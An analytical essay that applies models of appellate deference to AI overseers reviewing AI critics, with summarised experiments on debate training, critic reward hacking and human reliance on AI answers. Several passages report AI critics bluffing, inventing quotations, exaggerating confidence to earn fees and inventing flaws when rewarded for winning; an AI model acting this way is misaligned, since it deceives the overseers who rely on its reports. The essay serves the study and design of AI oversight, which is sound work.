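In the payments case, if the overseer's forty lines contain a role check that clearly blocks unauthorised refunds, *x* is close to 0, and the overseer should reject the report even if the critic is usually right. If the lines contain no role check, there could still be one elsewhere, so *x* is somewhere in the middle, and the overseer should accept the critic's conclusion.

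The claim that the specification requires a role check is closer to the version with *a* = 3, because once the overseer has the relevant wording, little of what it still can't see could change the answer.

Real evidence does not come with a score, but a company could estimate one by fully investigating past reports with similar visible evidence and counting how many of the reported flaws were real. Investigating only the reports the overseer had accepted would bias the count.

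The range also shows why a critic can deserve deference on some claims but not all. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general model of handing decisions to an AI. They prove that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the AI's values are almost the same as the person's. Handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational with much less agreement in values, if the AI is accurate enough.

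### What close cases reveal

The best range depends on *µ*, so a reviewer needs to know how reliable the lower level is. Baker and Kornhauser add a second case to show how an appeals court could learn this. The court at first thinks the judge is equally likely to be sound or biased. A biased judge ignores the text entirely. After the first case, the court knows how the judge ruled but not whether the ruling was correct.

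If the text scores 0.5, sound and biased judges both rule for the customer half of the time, so the ruling reveals nothing. If the text scores 0.25, a sound judge rules for the customer 25% of the time and a biased one 50%. The ruling is then informative:

| After the first case | Probability that the judge is sound | Best range for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Text scored 0.5, either ruling | 50% | 0.167 to 0.833 |
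| Text scored 0.25, judge ruled for the builder | 60% | 0.143 to 0.857 |
| Text scored 0.25, judge ruled for the customer | 33% | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The appeals court learns most from rulings near the edge of the range, where it is nearly indifferent between deferring and deciding for itself. Baker and Kornhauser call these the "close" cases, though the visible evidence in them strongly favors one side. Outside the range, the judge follows the court's instructions, so the court learns nothing from the rulings. The court therefore has a reason to start with a wider range than it would choose for a single case.

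Mistakes are also most likely at the edges of the range. For a judge who is sound with probability 0.8, the risk of a mistake under the best range is 8.3% at either edge and falls to zero when the text scores 0.5. An overseer that can ask for the rest of the code only occasionally should ask in cases near the edges. It would catch more mistakes there and also learn whether the critic had been right.

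A biased judge may rule against its own preference to protect its reputation. When the text scores 0.25, ruling for the builder instead of the customer widens the next range, which gives the judge an average of 0.057 fewer unwelcome outcomes. This is worthwhile only if the next case matters to the judge at least 17.5 times as much as this one. A critic that expected to review thousands of later programs, and cared about them, could easily have that much at stake.

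Biased judges cannot imitate sound ones perfectly. If they did, the appeals court could not tell the two apart by their rulings and would not trust a judge more for ruling well, so biased judges would have no reason to keep up the imitation. Baker and Kornhauser assume that sound judges always rule as the appeals court wants, but they note that in other models of reputation, good agents also distort what they report to avoid looking bad.

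### Track records that mislead

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study the reputation of an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The agent knows its chance of success and tells the user whether its confidence is high or low. The user finds out whether the agent can do a task only by letting it try. Like the reviewer in the court model, the user learns from the decisions they leave to someone else.

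Arghal and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about its fees will not keep reporting honestly. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. They then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

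The effect carried over to real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time inside it. A user who knows that the agent exaggerates can partly correct for this, but Arghal and colleagues calculate that 71% of the harm would remain, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

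The model stood to earn fees, and a critic with nothing to gain from being believed might report more honestly. Still, an overseer should base its estimate of *µ* on how often the critic has been right, not on how confident it sounds.

A count of past reversals is a poor measure of a judge's reliability. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen, 2015) found that appeals courts overturned Black federal trial judges more often than white ones, by up to 10 percentage points, even after accounting for the judges' experience, their professional ratings and the makeup of the appeals panels. If appeals courts treated reversals as evidence of unreliability, they would defer less to Black judges, overturn them more often, and then take the new reversals as further evidence. An overseer that distrusted a critic for a bad reason could reinforce its own distrust in the same way.

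Tests with planted bugs avoid this, because the right answers do not come from the overseer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes something similar for government agencies that use AI. Under its "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had examined its AI systems and documented the results, rather than whether the AI-assisted reasoning was correct. This would reward agencies for testing, but a well-documented audit can show that a system is unreliable, so an overseer should look at the results of the tests as well as whether they took place.

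### When real flaws are rare

The model assumes that weak and strong local facts are equally common. Suppose the text scores 0.3 and the judge is sound with probability 0.8, as before. A ruling for the customer is then correct 88% of the time. Now suppose testimony above 0.7 occurs in 3% of cases instead of 30%, while testimony between 0.5 and 0.7 still occurs in 20%. The same ruling is then correct only 43% of the time, and the appeals court should overturn it. Serious flaws may be just as rare in a mature program that engineers have reviewed many times, so an overseer should ask for more visible support before accepting a report of one.

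Shared and local facts may also be related. If one programmer wrote the whole program, carelessness in the forty visible lines suggests carelessness elsewhere, so the overseer can infer more for itself. But the critic chose those lines, and it may have chosen the ones that best support its report. If so, the score overstates the evidence, even if the critic reports every fact accurately.

The mix of cases can change too. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable AI meets different problems from those a person would have faced. A critic that learns to look for subtler flaws will send the overseer a different mix of reports, and a range based on the old mix may no longer fit.

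*Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a person who doesn't know how common different cases are and knows only the largest bias an agent could have. A rule set for that largest bias protects the person in every kind of case and against every smaller bias. A cautious court in Baker and Kornhauser's model could similarly treat every judge as biased and use the range 0.25 to 0.75. Its error rate would never exceed 12.5%, however likely the judge was to be biased. But if the judge had a 0.8 probability of being sound, the court would be wrong in 7.5% of cases, which is worse than always deferring.

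### Careless and hostile critics

Even the biased judge in this model understands the testimony perfectly, whereas an AI critic may misread the code. Talley's *A Model of Hierarchical Judicial Auditing* allows for such mistakes, along with differences in ideology and the cost of reviewing a decision.

A small change to Baker and Kornhauser's model shows how much the type of fault matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a critic is faulty, and compare three things that a faulty critic might do:

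| A faulty critic | Best range of *x* | Errors with the best range | Errors if the overseer always defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the shared facts | 0.083 to 0.917 | 4.2% | 5% |
| Guesses at random | 0.1 to 0.9 | 9% | 10% |
| Always gives the wrong answer | 0.2 to 0.8 | 16% | 20% |

The ranges look fairly similar, but the error rates differ by a factor of almost four. If the overseer were certain that the critic was faulty, the ranges would differ too, because the overseer should still defer in half of all cases to a critic that ignores the shared facts, but never to one that guesses. If the critic is careless, the overseer also can't be sure that a conclusion which agrees with the visible evidence is correct. The critic can pass a flawed program whose visible lines look fine, and the overseer would have no reason to doubt the approval.

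*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines an AI that either shares its user's aim or has the opposite aim. In the paper's example, a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. A doctor gives the AI a new fact about each patient that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the groups differ in their need for treatment. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it. A hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything the doctor already knew. The doctor would then treat the whole larger group and help nobody.

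The doctor can limit the damage by giving the AI information that affects only a small share of patients. Fudenberg and Liang show where to impose such limits first. Suppose 65% of patients in one group need treatment and 52% in another. If the doctor thinks the chance that the AI is hostile is above 12.5%, the doctor should restrict it in the 65% group, where existing data already give some guidance. The threshold for restricting it in the 52% group is about 48%. Above 50%, the AI should get no extra information about anyone.

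The cutoff is the same for a critic that always gives the wrong answer. If there is at least a 50% chance that the critic is of this kind, the overseer should never defer to it. In both models, the reviewer should keep trusting the critic longest when the known facts are evenly balanced, because the reviewer then has the least to go on without help.

### Keeping to the announced range

Baker and Kornhauser assume that the appeals court sticks to the range it announced. In a single case, a court that reasons properly about what a ruling implies will want to do so anyway. For a judge who is sound with probability 0.8, the best lower limit is 0.083, which is the point where a ruling for the customer is exactly 50% likely to be correct.

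A court that looks only at the text will overturn too many rulings. When the text scores 0.1, the court may conclude that a ruling for the customer is 90% likely to be wrong, although the true figure is 44%. An overseer makes the same mistake if it forms its view from the forty lines alone and forgets that the critic's disagreement is evidence about the code the overseer cannot see.

Keeping the promise is harder when the court has widened the range to learn about the judge, because it then has to accept some rulings that it thinks are probably wrong. If the judge expects the court to overturn those rulings anyway, the court learns less from them. A company could build the range into software so that an AI overseer could not ignore it. But if the overseer also estimates *x*, it can move a case in or out of the range by changing its estimate.

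### When the reviewer's own aim is wrong

In Baker and Kornhauser's model, the appeals court's aim defines the right answer, and all wrong answers are equally bad. A judge who has a 20% chance of ignoring the text therefore gets the same range as one who is certain to underweight it slightly (*c* = 0.8).

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a case in which an AI must choose a number between 0 and 1 to match some condition in the world. The AI knows the right number but prefers one that is higher by some amount, its bias. The harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. The human's best response is to cap the AI's choice at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the AI certainly has a bias of 0.03, the cap is 0.97. If it has a 10% chance of a bias of 0.3 and is otherwise unbiased, the average bias is the same but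 the cap falls to about 0.905. When a few mistakes could do great harm, overseers therefore need to estimate the chance that a critic is biased separately from the size of the bias.

Bergemann and colleagues then add a monitor, which sees the AI's bias and regulates it on the human's behalf. The monitor is biased too, and prefers numbers that are 0.1 too high. Suppose the AI either has a bias of 0.3 or has none. How much power the monitor should have depends on how likely the AI is to be biased:

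| Chance that the AI is biased | Best power for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Approve the AI's choice or impose a fixed one |
| About 9% to 12% | Decide which choices the AI may make |
| Above about 12% | Set the AI's rewards |

A monitor that controls the AI's rewards can remove the AI's bias, but it introduces its own bias in the process. This is an improvement only if the AI is biased often enough. Similarly, an overseer with a slightly wrong rubric could make a good critic worse by retraining it to agree. The overseer would do less harm if it could only accept or reject the critic's reports.

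Sometimes the AI doesn't know the human's aim. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a human who knows her preferences and an AI that knows the quality of its proposals, but neither can see what the other knows. The AI decides when to ask her, and she decides when to override it. Similarly, a critic that seems biased may have been given unclear instructions, and clearer ones could help more than a narrower range.

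Bergemann and colleagues also design a set of reward schemes that leads even a biased monitor to produce the result the human wants. If the monitor misstates the AI's bias, the scheme gives the AI an incentive to make extreme choices that the monitor dislikes. But the monitor has to know the AI's bias exactly, and an overseer weaker than the critic is unlikely to.

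## Critics that shade the facts they report

The biased judge in Baker and Kornhauser's model makes wrong decisions but never misstates the evidence. Real trial judges also write down what happened, and appeals judges who defer on the facts have to work from that account. An overseer depends on a critic in the same way when the critic describes code that the overseer has not seen. If training has given the critic a reason to prefer one outcome, its description may favor that outcome, however skilled the critic is.

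### Judge, witness or party

Appeals judges defer to a trial judge because she has no stake in the result and has heard both sides. They do not defer to a witness, whose account can be trusted only as far as cross-examination and other evidence have tested it, and still less to the parties, who want to win.

An AI critic could resemble any of these, depending mainly on what its developer rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained critics at Google DeepMind under several rewards. Each critic read a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem and commented on it. In two of the set-ups, a weaker model then read the comments and voted on whether the final answer was correct. The courtroom labels here are an inference:

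| Role | What earns the critic a reward |
|---|---|
| Judge | Its own verdict matches the answer key |
| Honest witness | The weaker model reaches the correct verdict |
| Party | The weaker model rejects the solution, even if it is correct |

The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well with a judge's reward, but improved only slowly with a witness's reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's votes may have been too erratic for the critic to learn much from, or too hard to change.

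A critic trained on a judge's reward can still be slanted if its training examples are unbalanced. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes a model that learned to call nearly every solution wrong. It stopped when the researchers gave it equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. A critic that reads only the finished work also gets no defense of it from the model that produced it. A company could fix that by letting the worker model answer a draft critique before the critic settles its findings.

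Instructing a critic to be neutral is not enough to make it neutral. Kenton and colleagues told some of the critics with a party's reward to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and told others to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both kinds rarely conceded and often picked at small points. An overseer therefore needs to know what the developer rewarded as well as what the critic was told to do.

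### A driver at 52 miles an hour

In *The Fact-Law Distinction*, Shahshahani models a trial judge who can misstate the facts. Suppose the judge thinks the speed limit should be 60 miles an hour, the appeals court thinks it should be 50, and a driver was doing 52. The judge wants to acquit the driver. He can't do so by declaring a limit of 60, because the appeals court decides the law for itself. But it defers to him on the facts, so he reports that the driver was doing 48.

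The appeals court in the model has to accept this finding. It can still reach the right result by lowering the limit to just below 48 and convicting the driver, but the new limit, which is a worse rule, will then apply to everyone else in later cases.

An invented example shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose a police report puts the speed at 52 miles an hour, give or take 5, with every speed from 47 to 57 equally likely. Any finding in that range survives clear-error review. Assume the appeals court cares as much about getting this case right as about keeping the limit 4 miles an hour closer to 50.

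A judge who prefers a limit of 60 would acquit at any speed in the range, so the appeals court learns nothing about the driver's speed from his finding of 48. Based on the police report, there is a 70% chance that the driver was above 50. Convicting the driver instead of acquitting him would raise the chance of a correct result from 30% to 70%, a gain the court values at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 miles an hour. Lowering the limit to 48 would be a loss of 2, so the court lets the false finding stand. If the judge had reported 49, the loss would have been only 1 and the court would have lowered the limit, so the larger misstatement is safer for him.

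If the police report had said 54, the judge could have reported no less than 49. The court would have lowered the limit in response, so the judge would have had no reason to misreport. An observer would see a limit of 50 in both cases and might think the court was simply committed to it. Shahshahani also finds a solution in which the court sometimes carries out its threat, leaving a limit that the court itself thinks is too low.

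He proves that deference on facts always helps the trial judge in this model, but helps the appeals court only if the two want similar rules. Their preferred limits must differ by less than the margin of error in the record. The police report of 52 illustrates why:

| Trial judge's preferred limit | Wrong results if the court defers | Wrong results if it relies on the police report |
|---|---|---|
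| 51 | 10% | 30% |
| 60 | 70% | 30% |

The judge who prefers 51 disagrees with the appeals court only about drivers between 50 and 51. For all other drivers, he uses what he knows to correct the police report, which benefits the appeals court.

In the model, as the two courts' aims move apart, false findings first become more common, then less common, and eventually level off. The judge has more cases to misreport, but the appeals court also becomes more suspicious and more willing to respond.

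Shahshahani's real-world example is "dropsy" testimony. In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court barred state prosecutors from using illegally obtained evidence. Police officers, who had been testifying that they searched people for little or no reason, then began to testify that suspects had panicked and dropped the evidence on the ground. Shahshahani suggests that some judges who disliked the new rule may have knowingly accepted false stories, whereas most accounts assume that judges couldn't tell when officers were lying. He concedes that nobody can verify his suggestion directly.

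The same thing could happen with a critic that is rewarded whenever the overseer upholds its report. This is an inference from the model. Suppose the overseer judges for itself how serious a flaw is but defers to the critic on facts about code the overseer has not seen. It will then uphold claims worded as facts more often than claims worded as judgements, and training will push the critic towards wording its claims as facts. In the payments case, the critic might replace "this missing check is serious" with "any customer can issue a refund", even though it may have established only that the refund function contains no check of its own.

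If an overseer suspected this but had to accept the finding, it could respond only by loosening the release rule, for example by deciding that missing role checks no longer block a release. The next program that really lacked a role check would then be released too. Unlike the appeals court in the model, an overseer can send the claim back and ask which paths through the code the critic followed.

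### Careless critics and slanted critics

A reviewer may doubt a decision because the first decision-maker is careless or biased, and these problems call for different checks. In *Judicial Auditing*, Spitzer and Talley (2000) find that review aimed at imprecision tends to be even-handed, while review aimed at political bias depends on which way the first decision went. For example, a court that suspects a tribunal of favouring employers has more reason to look at its rulings for employers than at its rulings against them.

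Suppose two critics each examine 100 programs, half of them flawed, and each makes 20 mistakes:

| | Flaw reports that are wrong | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Careless critic | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Critic that leans towards reporting flaws | 20 of 70 | 0 of 30 |

An overseer with time to check 20 conclusions would find about four of the careless critic's mistakes however it divided its time between flaw reports and approvals. With the slanted critic, it would find about six if it checked only flaw reports, but about three if it split its time equally. When a critic that leans towards reporting flaws says that a program is sound, the overseer has good reason to believe it.

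The overseer first needs to know whether a critic tends to report too many faults or too few. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject code that meets its requirements, and that more detailed prompts can make them report more faults that do not exist. But the models also passed some faulty code. Models can be too lenient when they assess their own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a mathematical proof and analyse it in one go. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. A company should therefore test each critic on sound programs as well as on programs with planted bugs.

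Spitzer and Talley add that political diversity among the first decision-makers may reduce the effort that review takes. A company might get a similar benefit from two critics with opposite leanings. If the critic that usually finds fault approves a program, or the one that usually defends the work reports a flaw, the overseer can spend its time elsewhere.

### When only the worker model can object

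Appeals can slant a trial judge's decisions even when she favours neither side. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models such a judge. She wants the case to end in the right result, but a reversal would embarrass her and take up her time. Only the losing side appeals, and the side with more resources is more likely to find a mistake.

If the judge cares more about avoiding reversal than about reaching the right result, she favours the stronger side in close cases, because the weaker side is less likely to expose an error. If she cares more about the right result, she favours the weaker side, because if she is wrong, the stronger side will probably prove it and the appeals court will correct her. She is impartial only if she cares about both equally.

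Appeals also change how hard a judge works. If she cares more about reaching the right result than about avoiding reversal, she investigates less than she would without appeals, because she counts on the losing side to find her mistakes.

The appeals court knows about the trial judge's slant, but if the slant is not too large, the court still upholds her ruling unless the losing side proves an error. When an appeal shows no error, the court can't tell whether the losing side found nothing or found something that hurt its own case and left it out. The court is wary of the losing side because, unlike a judge, that side wants to win.

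If a company lets only the worker model contest critiques, then in Hübert's terms only one side of every case has a lawyer. The worker will contest reports of flaws but never approvals, so approvals will go unchallenged.

A simplified version of his model shows the effect. The worker manages to disprove half of the critic's false flaw reports. The critic earns one point if the final outcome is right, and loses some number of points whenever the overseer overturns it. An impartial critic would report a flaw whenever the chance of one was above 50%, but the penalty changes that:

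| Points lost when overturned | Chance of a flaw above which the critic gains by reporting it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 75% |

Suppose the chance of a flaw is 60% and the penalty is 2. Reporting the flaw has a 60% chance of being correct and earning one point, which adds 0.6 points on average. It also has a 40% × ½ = 20% chance of being false and disproved by the worker, which earns one point for the right outcome but loses two for the penalty. The average total is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. Approving the program also earns 0.4 points on average, because it has a 40% chance of being sound.

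If there is no penalty for false reports, the critic reports unlikely flaws and leaves the worker to disprove them. If the penalty is large, the critic doesn't report even some flaws that are more likely than not, and nobody objects to the omission. A company annoyed by false reports might raise the penalty and be pleased that fewer objections succeed, while releasing more flawed programs.

In this version, a penalty of exactly one point removes the slant, but a company may not know how strongly training has made a critic avoid being overturned. Making both kinds of mistake equally easy to expose would be safer. For example, the company could let a second model contest approvals and apply the same penalty when that model proves a flaw. If the second model is much weaker than the worker, some of the slant will remain.

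### Critics that gain by winning

Recent experiments suggest that the danger is real, though its size depends on the judge. In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both solver and critic. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did.

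The trained critic sometimes identified steps that the solver had skipped. At other times it criticized the problem's wording, for example for not making clear whether it meant real or complex numbers. Criticisms of the wording seldom got a majority of the votes but occasionally got a few, which was enough to earn some reward.

The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words. The critic then mainly bluffed, regularly inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. It also put its claims in bold and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed.

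A critic rewarded for winning, as a party is, can still be useful. With the normal judge and a word limit on critiques, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The critic also made it harder for the solver to fool the judge as training went on. But without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

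Letting the solver reply improved the weakened judge's judgements. The judge focused more on the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. But neither the solver nor the critic became more honest, and the solver's replies also used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct.

A critic rewarded only for reaching the right verdict may still invent flaws. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's, so the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing problems that did not exist. An overseer that checked only the verdict would miss the invented problems.

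Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting real security flaws, can fail when false reports take almost no effort to make. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl permanently closed its bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Models of courts do not predict exactly what a critic will learn. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models on a form of debate that in theory rewards honesty. One model made claims, and the other estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Training led to strategies that exploited the estimating model's weaknesses, or to uninformative debates. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, but they used very small models, so larger ones might do better. The same mismatch could lead a critic to shade the facts more or less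 than Shahshahani's or Hübert's model implies.

### Evidence that the overseer can check

The best reply to these worries is that a critic can't shade a fact that the overseer can check. In the speeding example, if a radar log had narrowed the margin of error from 5 miles an hour to 1, the true speed would be between 51 and 53, and a finding of 48 would be clearly erroneous. A line of code or a test result can similarly show that a claim in a critique is wrong.

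Shao and colleagues used this idea to stop their verifier from inventing problems. They trained a second model to check whether the problems the verifier listed existed and justified its score, then made the verifier's reward depend on that check too. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The second model graded the analyses, so part of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to write what that model rated highly.

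Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, go further and require every critique to come with evidence checkable from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a failed test. They had eight language models write mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. A stronger model agreed with 88% to 96% of the critiques, depending on which model had written them. The share of correct answers varied far more, from 16% to 99%, so even models that were bad at solving the problems could point out errors reliably. But Marro and colleagues did not train these critics to win, so the result does not show how well the requirement would work against a critic that had learned to bluff.

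Evidence helps only if someone checks it. The weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had the whole solution and still accepted invented quotations. A text search would have exposed them, so a company should have software compare every quotation with the original before the overseer reads the critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helps only if the judge treats its statements as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize". Their critics could agree or disagree with an answer, which made them more like witnesses than parties, but the judge still had to check their claims.

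A critic can also mislead by leaving things out. It might accurately quote a refund function that contains no role check but omit the line elsewhere that performs one. *Getting Their Way* (Hübert, 2019) studies a trial judge who can hide facts but not falsify them. A critic is in roughly the same position if the overseer always verifies its quotations. Deferring to such a judge can be worthwhile even if she is biased, because she may otherwise have no reason to investigate. The easier it is for her to record what she found, the more suspicious it is when she reports nothing.

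By the same reasoning, if a critic says that no role check exists anywhere but doesn't list the files it searched, the overseer should ask for the list, since providing it takes almost no effort. But the overseer should not reject every report that lacks complete proof. In Hübert's model, the judge stops investigating when the higher court is too suspicious. Training could similarly teach a critic to stop investigating if the overseer rejected careful reports as often as careless ones.

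No quotation can prove that something is absent, but a test may settle the matter. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to challenge such reports, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist. In the payments case, an engineer could log in to a test copy of the program as a customer and request a refund. If the refund went through, it would no longer matter what the critic had gained by reporting the flaw. If the program refused, the engineer would still have to try the other routes to the refund function.

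Some claims have no such test. Marro and colleagues warn that their method does not suit subjective questions, and whether a flaw is serious enough to block a release can be subjective.

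## Experiments on how well overseers judge AI critiques

The appeals court in Baker and Kornhauser's model always weighs the evidence correctly, but a real overseer may believe a false critique or reject a true one. Researchers can measure how often this happens by using questions whose answers they already know.

Early experiments by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues showed that AI critiques help people find flaws, though critics also invent some. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that McAleese's critic outperformed individual people, but that teams of a person and the critic did no better than the critic alone. This raises the question of what the person adds.

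### Plain deference as a baseline

An overseer that accepts everything a critic reports is right as often as the critic is, without having to read anything. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that researchers should test whether an oversight method does better than this deference.

Many experiments have used a baseline that is easier to beat. They tell a model to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half of the time. Recchia and colleagues prefer a baseline called open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct. They knew of no published test with a leading model in which a method using human judges had beaten open consultancy.

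The symbols introduced for override rates show why deference is hard to beat. As before, *e* is the share of the critic's conclusions that are wrong, and *h* and *f* are the shares of wrong and correct ones that the overseer rejects. On yes-or-no questions, the overseer improves on plain deference only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

*h* has to be more than three times *f* if the critic is wrong 25% of the time, and more than 19 times *f* if the critic is wrong only 5% of the time. So the same overseer may improve on a mediocre critic's results but make a good critic's results worse.

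In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to get the right answer. They suggest that many people had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

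Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy. But if they did, their success depended on knowing things the model didn't know, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. The strategy doesn't require being able to notice when a model is wrong.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. Participants judged answers rather than critiques, but much like overseers, they had to decide whether to believe a model that might know more than they did.

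For the smaller task, the researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, an older one called GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

Participants first guessed the answer and stated how confident they were. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, about seven minutes per question, and gave a final answer. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as asking for specific facts first or presenting each answer as a separate true-or-false question. Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments beforehand, one for each answer.

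| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Talking to the model helped people a great deal, but they would have done at least as well by copying its answers. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were also more accurate than the others on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was not reliably higher.

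People reached the correct answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they noticed contradictions in what the model said, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the correct answer and argued for it. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model skilled at deception, or one whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

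### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

The larger experiment gave people more time and a way to check the model's claims. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. The researchers told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

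Half the participants also received a list of questions that the model suggested they research. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The model recommended looking up the two words it had translated as "cry" and "scream".

The suggestions did not help. People who received them answered 73% of the questions correctly and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 67 people who took part first, those with suggestions did worse by a small but statistically significant amount. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had clearer instructions and could earn $15 for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better ones might have helped.

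The more worrying result was that research made participants in both groups more confident in the model's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Participants stated their confidence before reading the answer, after reading it, and after their research. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the research did help them distinguish between the two, but not enough to make them less confident in the wrong ones.

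In a shorter version of the paper published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues quote some participants' explanations. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. They call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

An overseer could make the same mistake with the payments program by treating the lack of a role check in its forty lines as confirmation that no check exists anywhere.

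Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that seeing the AI's answers, which were right three-quarters of the time, made people more accurate.

### Showing people evidence without a verdict

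Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind did better than always deferring to the AI by asking people to judge only the cases in which the AI was unsure. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. The researchers measured its confidence by how much these ratings agreed, so they didn't have to rely on what the AI reported about its own confidence.

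The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where its ratings agreed least, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. A company with only one overseer per critique should expect a smaller gain, because it would have no majority vote.

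The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only the search results and relevant quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

This resembles giving an appeals judge the evidence without the trial judge's finding, though the comparison is an inference, and real appeals judges know the finding before they start. A company could try this approach by showing an overseer the refund function and the relevant sentence of the specification, asking for a judgement, and only then revealing the critique.

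But as people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards the AI's conclusion became harmful. A company that tests its overseers only when they start work may therefore keep using assistance that no longer helps them.

### When a critic improves an AI judge

AI overseers can also make good or bad use of critiques. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy of the stronger model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also ruled on solutions after hearing only from the model that wrote them, as in open consultancy.

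The researchers scored judges on a measure called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. A judge that approved everything would get a poor score. They also read samples of the judges' explanations to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
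|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
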